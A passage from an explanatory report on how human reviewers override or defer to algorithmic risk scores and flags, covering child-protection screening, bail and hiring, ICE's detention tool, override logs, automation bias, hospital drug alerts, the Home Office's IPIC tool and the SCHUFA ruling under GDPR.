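Some time after the launch, staff discovered that the live database queries had been returning zeros for some inputs. A parent with a long record could appear to have none. Information about the adults in a case also changed over time, which produced smaller mismatches. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated from the correct data. Most were equal or close, but some differed by enough to add or remove the mandatory label. The analysis covers 11,802 reports from before and after the launch and excludes those the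 law requires the county to investigate.

The tool changed which reports workers screened in. The overall share stayed at about 45% after it was introduced, probably because the number of investigators limits the number of investigations. Among reports whose recalculated score would have made them mandatory screen-ins, the share screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers did not always follow the mandatory label, however. They screened in 66% of all reports that displayed it and 57% of those that displayed it only because of wrong inputs. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels and, since the 66% covers right and wrong labels together, slightly less than 34% of the right ones. Overrides were modestly more common when the label was wrong, but a family that the software had wrongly labelled was still more likely than not to be investigated.

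Workers did much better with scores that were too low. Among reports displayed with a score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. Among reports that should have been mandatory screen-ins, the screen-in rate was about the same whatever the displayed score, even when the placement score shown was more than 12 points too low. Investigators' later decisions suggest that the reports with underestimated scores were serious. Among investigated families in the 11–15 band, investigators opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

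De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people who could override the software reduced the harm from its errors. The evidence supports this, but the study is retrospective, and the fault did not affect families at random. The zeros could erase history only for families that had one, so the underestimated reports probably involved more troubled families, whose calls may also have sounded more alarming. The benchmark, the recalculated score, also comes from the model, so a worker who agrees with it has agreed with a better-informed version of the model, which may itself be wrong about the child. The decision to open a case is a partial check on this, but an official makes it, and only for families the hotline has already sent for investigation.

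The workers also had the original records on another screen, and they had learned to read them before the tool existed. A worker who read the file and ignored the score would have produced much the same results. The study therefore shows that a wrong score need not mislead staff who can see the correct data, but not that people can recognise a wrong score from the score alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool's launch, who never practised without a score, would do as well.

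### Bail judges, hiring managers and a randomised trial

Overrides look much worse where the software is working properly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied judges who see an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial and may override it. The data come from one American city and begin in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. When they overrode the recommendation, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most did no better than if they had picked the cases at random. The 90% figure is the same in the 2023 working paper and the 2025 journal version.

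Angelova and colleagues also found that the remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Banning overrides in bail cases would therefore prevent good ones as well as bad ones, but giving every judge the same freedom to override will produce mostly bad ones.

Pressure to justify decisions doesn't seem to improve overrides. A companion study, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, then reverted soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed in that period, so the judges were overriding less often but were no better at choosing when to do it.

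Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that hire low-skilled service workers in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018). After the firms introduced a job test that sorted applicants into green, yellow and red, new workers stayed about 15% longer on average. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant while a green one was waiting. When applicant pools were similar, the managers who made the most exceptions had hires who left sooner. If those managers had made exceptions because they noticed something the test missed, their hires should have stayed at least as long as everyone else's.

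Hoffman, Kahn and Li also looked at output per hour for some of the workers and found no sign that those managers had accepted shorter stays in return for other qualities, such as speed or good manners. But their evidence concerns routine jobs in which staff turnover is the main problem, and a manager choosing a head of research might well know things that a test doesn't measure.

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial in child protection, described in *Better Together?* (2025). Teams deciding whether to investigate reports could see an algorithm's risk score for only some of them, chosen at random. Among children whose teams had the score, hospital visits for injuries fell by roughly 30%. The gain did not come from teams simply following the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that because the score covered the family's recorded history, teams could focus more on what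 the caller had reported.

The trial is stronger evidence than the Allegheny study because access to the score was randomized, and because hospitals treat injured children whether or not anyone investigated the family. It shows that teams with the score did better than teams without it, but it does not test individual overrides. Serious injuries are also rare enough that the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 30%.

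These results conflict less than they seem to, because the reviewers had different information. In Allegheny County, the score was wrong because its inputs were wrong, and the workers could see the correct data. In the child-protection trial, the teams had the caller's account, which the score did not use. Most bail judges and hiring managers seem to have had less additional information, or to have used it badly. An office that wants useful overrides should therefore check what information its reviewers have that the system lacks.

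### The US immigration detention tool

Overrides can also change the system they are meant to correct. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used the Risk Classification Assessment since 2012 to help decide whether to detain people during their deportation cases. The Obama administration hoped the tool would limit detention to people likely to flee or endanger the public.

The tool calculates one score for danger and one for flight risk. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reconstructs the scoring from over 1,700 pages of released documents. In the early version, a drink-driving or domestic violence charge adds 7 points to the danger score, even without a conviction, and so does an officer's finding that someone belongs to a gang. A total of 0–4 is low, 5–11 medium and 12 or more high. For flight risk, ties to the community subtract points. Living with close family takes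 off 1 and having a child who is a US citizen takes off 2, while having no stable address adds 2. A total of −5 or below is low, −4 to 1 medium and 2 or more high. The tool then looks up the two levels in a table, which ICE revised in 2014 and 2015.

| Danger | Flight risk | 2012–2013 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
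| Low | High | Detain, bond possible | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, no bond |
| Medium | High | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain, no bond |
| High | Low | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain, no bond |
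| High | Medium or high | Detain, bond possible | Detain, no bond | Detain, no bond |

The table does not apply where the law requires detention. Separate rules cover people with old deportation orders or special vulnerabilities, such as pregnancy or serious illness. An ICE officer interviews the person, runs the tool and notes any disagreement with its recommendation, and a supervisor then decides. Supervisors must explain in writing any departure from a recommendation, but they don't have to explain their decision when the tool's recommendation is "supervisor decides".

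The supervisors had some good grounds for overriding the tool. Officials acknowledged from the start that it left out threats to national security, whether the person might win the right to stay, and whether the home country would take them back. Someone with a strong claim to stay has a reason to turn up in court. But the supervisor never sees the person, according to *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* (Koulish, 2017), and so can consider such facts only if the officer writes them down.

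Koulish examined 592 assessments made in Baltimore in spring 2013. The tool recommended release in 0.8% of them, or about five cases, and supervisors overrode most of those. It recommended detention in 77.2% and left 20.9% to supervisors, who chose detention in 57.1% of those cases. In all, supervisors detained 81.1%.

These figures also imply many overrides towards leniency. The cases left to supervisors account for about 12 points of the 81.1%, so at most about 69 points can come from people the tool recommended for detention. If all the shares use the same 592 cases, supervisors declined to detain about one in ten of the people the tool recommended for detention, or nearly 50 people. Supervisors were far more likely to override a given release recommendation, which suggests they were harsher than the tool. But the tool recommended release so rarely that a count of overrides would suggest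 they were more lenient.

Larger datasets suggest that overrides tend to be harsher than the tool's recommendations. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, used 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016. In two versions of the tool that they compared closely, officers objected to the recommendation in 29.2% of cases that the tool rated a low danger and in 7.6% of those it rated high. They read the gap as a preference for detention. That is plausible, but the measure doesn't record whether an officer wanted detention or release, and under the early table a person with a low danger rating could still get a recommendation to detain. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, separated the two directions and found that officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time and almost never overrode recommendations to detain. In one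 study of criminal courts that Hausman cites, judges leaned towards release, overriding 12% of release recommendations and more than half of the recommendations to detain.

Some objections seem to have had little to do with the person in the file. Koulish and Calvo report that officers' overall rate of objection rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 presidential election approached, while the version of the tool stayed the same. The officers' union endorsed Donald Trump that September. Officers objected in 26% of low-danger cases over a 44-day period that included the endorsement, but in 43.5% on the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the day after that. Two days is a short period, and the mix of cases also shifted before the election. Still, the jump would be hard to explain if officers had been responding only to facts that the tool lacked.

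### When the rules follow the overrides

According to Evans and Koulish, ICE revised the tool in January 2014 to reduce overrides by recommending detention for more people with criminal records and release for more people with family ties and no record. Both changes fit the Baltimore figures, in which supervisors overrode the tool sometimes toward detention and sometimes toward release.

For example, a woman with no criminal record who lived with her family, had been at the same address for a year and had a US citizen child scored −4 for flight risk in 2013. That was medium, so a supervisor decided her case. From January 2014, each of the three ties was worth −3, so she scored −9 and the tool recommended release. From February 2015, each tie was worth −1, but entering the country without permission after 1 January 2014 added 14. If she had done so, she scored 11, which was high, and the decision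 went back to a supervisor. Her likelihood of appearing in court had not changed. The 14 points reflected the administration's policy of giving priority to deporting recent arrivals.

Learning from overrides can improve a rule. Until 2015, two recent traffic offences were enough for the tool to rate someone a medium danger. The 2015 revision stopped counting most such offences, which Evans and Koulish regard as a better reflection of real threats. But an agency should change a rule to match its reviewers' decisions only if it has checked that those decisions were right. Otherwise, a falling override rate shows only that the tool's results now match what staff would have decided anyway. Evans and Koulish argue that this is largely what happened, and that local practice shaped the tool meant to reform it.

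On 5 June 2017, under the Trump administration, ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release. It also cut by two-thirds the number of cases sent to supervisors with no recommendation, so the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. Hausman compared decisions just before and just after that date. Releases, with or without bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. It is very unlikely that the people ICE was arresting became twice as risky overnight, so officers who judged each case on its facts should have begun overriding many more recommendations. Officers overrode them only slightly more often, and supervisors reversed more of the releases that officers did order.

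Officers may have taken the new settings as an instruction, which in effect they were. Unlike bail judges, ICE's officers answer to the managers who changed the software. In Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, ICE spokesman Matthew Bourke defended the change by saying that the tool could still make recommendations on bond and refer a case to an officer. But the released documents show that the tool had stopped recommending bond in 2015. Officers could still release people but rarely did. According to *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021), ICE was detaining nearly everyone without bond by 2019, whatever their risk level.

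### Judging an override when half the outcomes are missing

The immigration figures don't measure how many overrides were wrong. A person in detention can't miss a court date, so an officer who detains everyone will have no recorded mistakes. Every screening system has some outcomes it can't observe, but which ones are missing differs between systems.

| Decision | If the reviewer lowers the risk | If the reviewer raises the risk |
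|---|---|---|
| Bail or immigration detention | The person goes free, and the agency sees whether they come back | The person is locked up, and nobody sees what they would have done |
| Benefit inquiry | The office closes the file, and any overpayment stays hidden | The office investigates and finds out |
| Child-protection call | Nobody visits, and later harm may appear in a new call or a hospital record | Someone visits, which may itself change what happens |

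Judging reviewers by visible outcomes is unfair and easy to exploit. A bail judge's bad releases make the news, while her needless detentions go unseen. A benefit caseworker faces the opposite problem, because an inquiry that finds nothing goes on her record but a flag she wrongly dropped does not.

Comparing reviewers who get similar cases can fill part of the gap. Suppose a court assigns cases by rota, so that two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. Judge Adams releases 900, of whom 180 miss court or commit an offence. Judge Brown releases 800, of whom 155 do. To see whether Brown chose well, an analyst starts with Adams's 900, whose outcomes are known, and removes 100.

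| How the analyst removes 100 of Adams's 900 releases | Failures among the 800 left |
|---|---|
| At random | 160 |
| By taking the 100 with the highest risk scores, 45 of whom failed | 135 |
| Brown's actual result with 800 releases | 155 |

Brown did slightly better than chance and clearly worse than the score, although nobody knows what any of her detained defendants would have done. The comparison works only if the rota is close to random and if Brown would also have detained the 100 whom Adams detained. It is more informative about groups of decisions than about single ones. Angelova and colleagues use more elaborate statistics, but they face the same problem and also rely on how cases happened to reach different judges.

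Offices that run inquiries can check overrides more easily than courts can, because they can investigate a random sample of the flags their reviewers dropped. They can then use the share of bad cases in that sample directly in the cut-off rule. Randomly releasing people whom a judge wants to detain would be much harder to defend. Another option is to vary access to the score, as Grimon and Mills did, and judge the results by an outcome that other people record for everyone. Hoffman, Kahn and Li could check overrides without an experiment, because managers sometimes later hired green applicants they had first passed over. These workers stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them.

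### What an override log must record

All of these methods need records that many systems don't keep. The faults in the cases above suggest what a log should contain.

| Entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The score, recommendation and rule version on the screen at the time | A later recalculation may differ from what the reviewer saw |
| The input values behind the score | Nobody can tell a data fault from a bad rule |
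| The final decision in every case, including those where the reviewer agreed | The office can count overrides but can't work out rates |
| The direction of each override | Harsh and lenient overrides get added together, as in the ICE officers' objections |
| The ground, with the source of any new fact | A real broken leg looks the same as a hunch |
| Who decided, and who approved or reversed it | A supervisor's reversal hides the officer's original choice |
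| What happened later, and whether a bad outcome could have come to light | Silence counts as success |

The input values are the easiest part of the log to forget. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reproduce the Allegheny fault, so they could not work out what wrong scores it would have given to reports from before the launch. The log should also separate overrides from cases that the system leaves to a supervisor, since those cases have no recommendation to override. ICE could reduce its override rate by moving cases into that category, as it did in 2014 for people with a low danger rating and a high flight risk.

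Reviewers should have to record whether their reason for an override is a new fact or a different weighing of known facts, and where any new fact came from. A colleague can check an entry such as "Employer confirmed back pay by phone, 12 April", but not "Claimant seemed credible", even if it is true. If the same new fact keeps turning up, the office should add it to the rule.

Even a good log provides little evidence about one person's judgement. Suppose a caseworker drops 200 flags in a year, and the office investigates 50 of them at random and finds five overpayments. The rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 22%, so with a cut-off of 10% the office can't tell whether her overrides help. It will learn more by pooling overrides that different caseworkers made for the same reason. If it audits 500 flags that caseworkers dropped because of back pay and finds 30 overpayments,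 the rate is 6%, with an interval of about 4% to 8.5%. The whole interval is below the cut-off, so staff should keep dropping flags for that reason.

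## How reviewers come to rely on flags or on their own judgement

An audit can show which flags staff are right to dismiss, but collecting enough cases for one can take a year or more. Reviewers form their own view of a system much sooner, from the flags they review, and that view affects how carefully they read the next flag.

### Acting on flags and trusting silence

Psychologists call it compliance when a reviewer stops a payment because the system flagged it, and reliance when she lets a payment through unread because the system didn't flag it.

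A system's flags can be unreliable even when its decisions to clear people are reliable, or the reverse. How readily reviewers act on a flag should depend on precision, while how far they trust a decision to clear someone should depend on the share of cleared cases that are harmless. In the earlier example of 100,000 people with a base rate of 1%, only 31% of flags were right, but 99.9% of the people the system cleared were harmless (97,020 of 97,120). Reviewers therefore have reason to doubt the next flag after a false one, and to check cleared cases more closely after a miss.

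Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. On one screen, 32 students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball on target and pressed a key whenever a deliberately hard-to-read gauge left its safe range. Some worked unaided, while others had an automated voice that alerted them to failures and was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Over 80 half-minute trials, half with a failure, each faulty aid made 32 mistakes, either all false alarms or all misses. The researchers told the students which kind to expect.

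| | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were right | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Silences that were right | 40 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Students agreed with a correct alert | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Students agreed with a false alert | – | 35% | – |
| Students agreed with a correct silence | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Students agreed with a wrong silence | – | – | 5% |
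| Average time to respond to a failure after a correct alert | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

As expected, students whose aid missed failures watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures the aid missed. They still responded to its alerts as fast as students with a perfect aid did.

False alarms hurt performance more. Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond after a correct alert, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also kept watching the gauge while the aid was silent, although its silence was never wrong. During those periods, their joystick errors were about twice as large as those of students with a perfect aid, and they did worse on both jobs than students with no aid.

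Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms could lower their trust in the whole system. They also suggest that the students may have had a sensible reason to keep watching the gauge. When nearly half the alerts are wrong, doing so could help them judge the next one faster. The groups had only about eight students each, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

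In most screening offices, reviewers never see the cases the system clears, so they cannot check for misses themselves. They see false flags every day but hear of a miss only when something goes badly wrong. Staff can therefore distrust a system's flags for years without anyone checking whether it was right to clear the other cases.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and alert fatigue

Automation bias means relying on a system's output, or on the absence of a flag, despite available evidence that the system is wrong. Acting on a wrong flag is an error of commission, and overlooking a problem because the system raised no flag is an error of omission. For example, a benefits rater makes an error of omission if they read only an automated summary and so miss a diagnosis elsewhere in the file.

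A reviewer who agrees with a wrong flag might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement doesn't prove automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where someone judged correctly at first and then switched to the system's wrong answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar approach to compare people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants identified something, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias was 3.9% in one group and 9.0% in the other. The experiment covered only errors of commission, because participants could correct their answers only after seeing a recommendation.

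These rates may not apply to people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who are paid for short online tasks, and asked them questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of bias or none. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no incentive to check. This is reassuring about a pathologist who has time to look at the slide, but an official who has a long queue and never learns how her cases ended may be more like the online workers.

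Algorithm aversion means discounting a system's output after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the person. The students who watched the gauge when there was no alert, although the absence of an alert was always correct, came close to this and made more joystick errors as a result. They are not a clear example, because they may have been preparing for the next alert. Managers who hired yellow applicants ahead of green ones also discounted a useful test, but nobody showed that they did so because they had seen it fail.

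Alert fatigue is a loss of attention to flags because so many of them are false or trivial. The slow responses after correct alerts are a mild form, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. But these students were still paying attention, because they accepted 93% of correct alerts and only 35% of false ones. Reviewers who had stopped looking would have accepted both at about the same rate. Each student accepted about 37 correct alerts and 11 false ones, so their checking raised precision from 56% for all alerts to 77% for those they accepted.

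An office can use that comparison to find out what is wrong. Reviewers with a strong automation bias accept most flags, whether true or false. Aversion and fatigue both lead reviewers to drop true flags, but they need different remedies. Good evidence of the system's accuracy may persuade reviewers who distrust it, while those worn out by trivial flags need fewer of them.

### When dismissing every flag is reasonable

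Suppose a system sends a reviewer 100 flags, of which five are real cases (a precision of 5%). If she dismisses all of them unread, she is right 95 times but misses every real case. If she reads each file, she might find four real cases but wrongly uphold ten harmless ones, so she is right only 89 times. A manager who measured only accuracy would therefore favour dismissing every flag unread.

The last column of the next table measures harm instead, with a miss counted as nine times as bad as a false flag. The 10% cut-off used earlier comes from the same ratio.

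| What the reviewer does with 100 flags | Right decisions | Real cases found | Harm, measured in false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses all of them | 95 | 0 | 5 × 9 = 45 |
| Acts on all of them | 5 | 5 | 95 |
| Reads every file | 89 | 4 | 1 × 9 + 10 = 19 |

Reading the files now prevents 26 units of harm over 100 files. It is therefore now the best policy, as long as the burden of reading each file is less than about a quarter of the harm of one false flag.

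It is best only because the files contain information that separates real cases from harmless ones. If a file contains only the fact that triggered the flag, the reviewer knows only that each case has a 5% chance of being real. That is below the 10% cut-off, so she should dismiss all 100. The fault then lies in the system, which raises flags that nobody should act on. HMRC's temporary staff were nearly in this position without the payroll check, although far more than 5% of their flags were right.

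The reviewer is at fault if the file contained more useful information and she had time to open it, but she dismissed the flag without doing so. But an office may give her 100 flags, five of them real cases, and time to check only 20. If a score ranks the flags, she can start at the top. A yes/no rule doesn't rank them, so she would have to pick 20 at random and would find, on average, about one of the five real cases. However careful she was, she would miss the others because of the rule and the staffing.

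### Medication alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have unusually good records of dismissed flags. When a doctor prescribes a drug that could interact with one the patient already takes, the prescribing software interrupts with an alert, often including advice to monitor the patient, change the dose or stop one of the drugs. The doctor can follow the alert or override it.

Doctors override most drug interaction alerts. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* cites override rates of up to 90% and links high rates to low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction alerts for inpatients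 in 2020, or 92%.

An override rate doesn't show how many overrides were appropriate. If five alerts in 100 matter, a doctor who overrides 92 may have accepted all five or none of them. The reasons doctors entered in Medina also make the 92% less alarming. Doctors chose "Will Monitor as Recommended" in 33% of overrides and said they would adjust the dose as recommended in another 27%. So in about 60% of overrides, the doctor kept the drug but said they would take a precaution the alert had recommended. The other overrides amount to 37% of all alerts. However, the recorded reasons don't prove that anyone monitored the patient, and a busy doctor may pick any reason that closes the alert.

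Reviewers can better judge whether an override was appropriate by reading the patient's chart, which is slow, or by looking for earlier doses of the same drug, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* does. If a patient has taken a drug several times without harm, an allergy alert for it is probably false, and overriding it was probably right. Only doses taken after the allergic reaction count, because earlier ones show nothing about the current risk.

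Override rates can be much lower when alerts are more specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology, where many patients take painkillers for years.

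The patient's history explains much of the difference. For patients with an earlier prescription for this kind of painkiller, doctors overrode 845 of 1,412 alerts, or 60%. For the rest, they overrode 37 of 949, or 4%. The doctors evidently responded to something about the patient, and earlier use without harm is a sensible reason to override an alert. They might also have acted out of habit, since renewing a prescription is easier than changing it.

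The same data allow a small test of alert fatigue. The number of alerts rose from 232 in 2020 to 612 in 2024, but doctors overrode 40% of them in both years, and 34% to 38% in the years between. If more alerts had tired doctors, the override rate should have risen. But each doctor may have seen only a few of these alerts a year, so the figures don't rule out fatigue among doctors who face dozens a day.

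### What changes reliance over time

Reviewers' overreliance on flags is often attributed to a heavy workload, but the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that researchers mostly link automation bias to multitasking, but have also found it in people doing a single task, and that they disagree about the effect of time pressure. Automation bias may also depend on how hard the system's output is to check. If so, giving reviewers more time would help little if they still had no payslip to check the flag against.

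Feedback also shapes trust, but a benefit caseworker gets it only for the flags she pursues, so she can't tell a wrong dismissal from a right one. If the system's precision is 5%, about 36% of new caseworkers (0.95²⁰) would see no real case among their first 20 flags. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. A caseworker who stops reading flags after those 20 will never get the feedback that could change her mind.

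Reviewers also need a way to report errors to whoever keeps the data. In October 2024, the UK Home Office moved its border staff to a new watchlist system called Helios. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected wrong records in real time. After the move, staff could no longer get records amended through that team and had no dedicated channel for reporting errors, according to *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, a statement by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The department also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to say whose record was wrong.

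In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which couldn't act on them. The department then set up a temporary reporting system. Staff had used it to raise more than 6,500 incidents by March 2026, and the department removed around 5,000 incorrect records. An officer who recognises a wrong record but can't get it corrected has good reason to take the next flag less seriously.

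Blame for misses has the opposite effect. If a border officer lets through someone who later commits a crime, an inquiry may find her name in the log. If she stops a traveller who then misses a connecting flight, few people will trace that back to her. Following the flag therefore protects her even when she thinks it is wrong. The bail judges who followed more recommendations to detain just before elections fit this explanation.

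Staff can also lose the skill to judge without help, or never acquire it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which studies language models that check software for security faults, cites research on people who used such models for office work. Those with fluent assistance felt they understood a lot but learned the least. Office work differs from reviewing flags, but the finding gives some support to the worry about hotline workers in Allegheny County who have never practised without a score. An office could check for this by having staff judge a few cases a month unaided and tracking their accuracy over several years.

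The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also made fewer corrections.

### The Home Office's immigration case tool

The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to help decide which immigration cases staff should work on next. It applies yes/no rules to the department's records and produces a ranked list of cases, each with a recommended action. Staff accept or reject each recommendation, and the tool reportedly prompts them for a reason only when they reject one.

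Requiring an explanation for rejections but not for acceptances could greatly affect a reviewer's working day. Suppose a caseworker gets 60 recommendations, half of them wrong, and needs one click to accept each one but three minutes to explain a rejection. Correcting every mistake would take her an hour and a half, while accepting everything would take a minute or two.

The campaign group Privacy International complained to the ICO in August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. According to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, the group says "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

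The department had already defended the tool in a dispute over a freedom-of-information request. According to ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department said that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff "are encouraged to reject" inappropriate ones, and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. After accepting a recommendation, staff must still enter the action in a separate casework system to carry it out. The department also tests its data and rules every year on a random sample. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* reports that the department, replying to a later report by another campaign group, said more generally that AI does not replace human decisions.

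These points are relevant, especially the extra step after acceptance, which makes a careless click less dangerous. But the defence the ICO quotes doesn't address whether staff must give reasons only for rejections, so it neither confirms nor refutes the report. Encouragement also does little to offset three minutes spent typing reasons. The ICO accepted the department's description of the tool, but it was deciding whether parts of the user guides should stay secret, which didn't require testing how staff behave.

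The two sides also disagree about what IPIC is for. Privacy International says IPIC's recommendations relate to decisions on detention, removal and access to services. The Home Office says the tool is not used in decisions to impose removal directions or grant immigration bail, and only helps staff choose which case to move forward. Both descriptions could be partly true, since putting a person's case at the top of the list affects when officials consider acting against them.

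An office needs to know why staff reject recommendations, so dropping the request for reasons would be a poor solution. It could instead ask for a short reason for every acceptance and rejection, or for a reason for every rejection and a random tenth of acceptances. The first option would remove the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting. The second would only reduce it, but would make staff think about some of the recommendations they accept.

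### Remedies for misplaced reliance

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people making judgements with an AI system that they know is usually but not always right. It describes giving them meaningful help in judging the system as "non-trivial".

Explanations are the most popular remedy for over-reliance on AI advice, but according to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase it. They reduce it when checking the advice is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. A caseworker can easily check "Payroll wage 32% above declared wage" by asking Jansen about his March payslip. "Resembles earlier fraud cases" gives her nothing to check and may only make the flag more convincing.

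A confidence display shows the reviewer how likely a flag is to be right, which is in principle the number she needs, as long as someone has compared it with real outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias. The gauge experiment gives a reason for caution, because students whose aid gave false alarms still watched the gauge when the aid was silent. They could have trusted the silence, since Dixon and colleagues had told them which kind of mistake the aid would make. But they didn't know the exact error rate, and a number beside each alert might have worked better.

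Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to the studies cited in *Trusting the Tool*. But some participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* still followed wrong advice after giving their own answer first.

This remedy is awkward to use in screening because, if an office sends reviewers only flagged cases, they know what the system concluded before they open the file. To hide it, the office would have to mix in cases that the system had cleared. Adding one cleared case for every flag doubles the work, but if the office draws the cleared cases at random, it also gets the sample it needs to estimate how many cases the system misses. It takes less work to hide only the score and the reason for the flag until the reviewer has read the file and written down a provisional decision.

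Seeded test cases are invented files with known answers that managers slip into the queue. Reviewers can use them to get feedback on flags they dismiss, which ordinary work doesn't provide. If five of every 100 flags are true cases and an office adds five seeded true cases, ten of the 105 are true. The chance that a new reviewer sees no true case in her first 20 flags falls from 36% to about 14%, and her manager can tell her about any seeded case she dismisses. However, she may come to expect more real cases than there are and uphold more harmless flags.

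Seeded cases also give a rough measure of how well reviewers do. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 has a detection rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%, so an office would do better to pool results across a team. The seeded files must also look real. If all the invented tenants have the same employer, staff will learn to recognise the test files instead of learning to spot fraud.

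An office worried about automation bias should plant wrong flags as well as correct ones. A low rejection rate for the Home Office's IPIC tool could mean that its recommendations are good or that staff accept whatever appears. The Home Office could find out which by planting recommendations that rest on an obvious error in the file and counting how many of them staff reject. Since accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, the Home Office could withdraw the planted cases before anyone acted on them.

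## Whether human review makes an unreliable flag acceptable

Planted cases would show an office how well its reviewers do, but most offices defend their flags without such figures. Like HMRC and the Home Office, they point out that a person makes the final decision. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Nothing happens to a person until a human decides.
2. The reviewer has information that the system lacked.
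3. The reviewer has the time, skill and authority to reject the flag.
4. The office uses the errors that reviewers find to correct its rules and data.

If all of these conditions hold, an office can accept a system whose flags are mostly wrong, because what matters is how many decisions are wrong after review. Each condition has failed in at least one of the systems described so far.

### Nothing happens until a human decides

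Often a flag takes effect before anyone reviews it. The IRS holds a refund as soon as a filter selects the return, and HMRC stopped families' money before asking them anything. A reviewer who clears such a case ends harm that has already begun. An office can fix this without improving its flags by changing the order of its steps, as HMRC did when it began giving claimants a month to reply.

A process is harder to fix when a person makes the decision but the score has already determined the outcome. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

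She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply because a lender had made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that account in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The referring German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself the decision. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated it.

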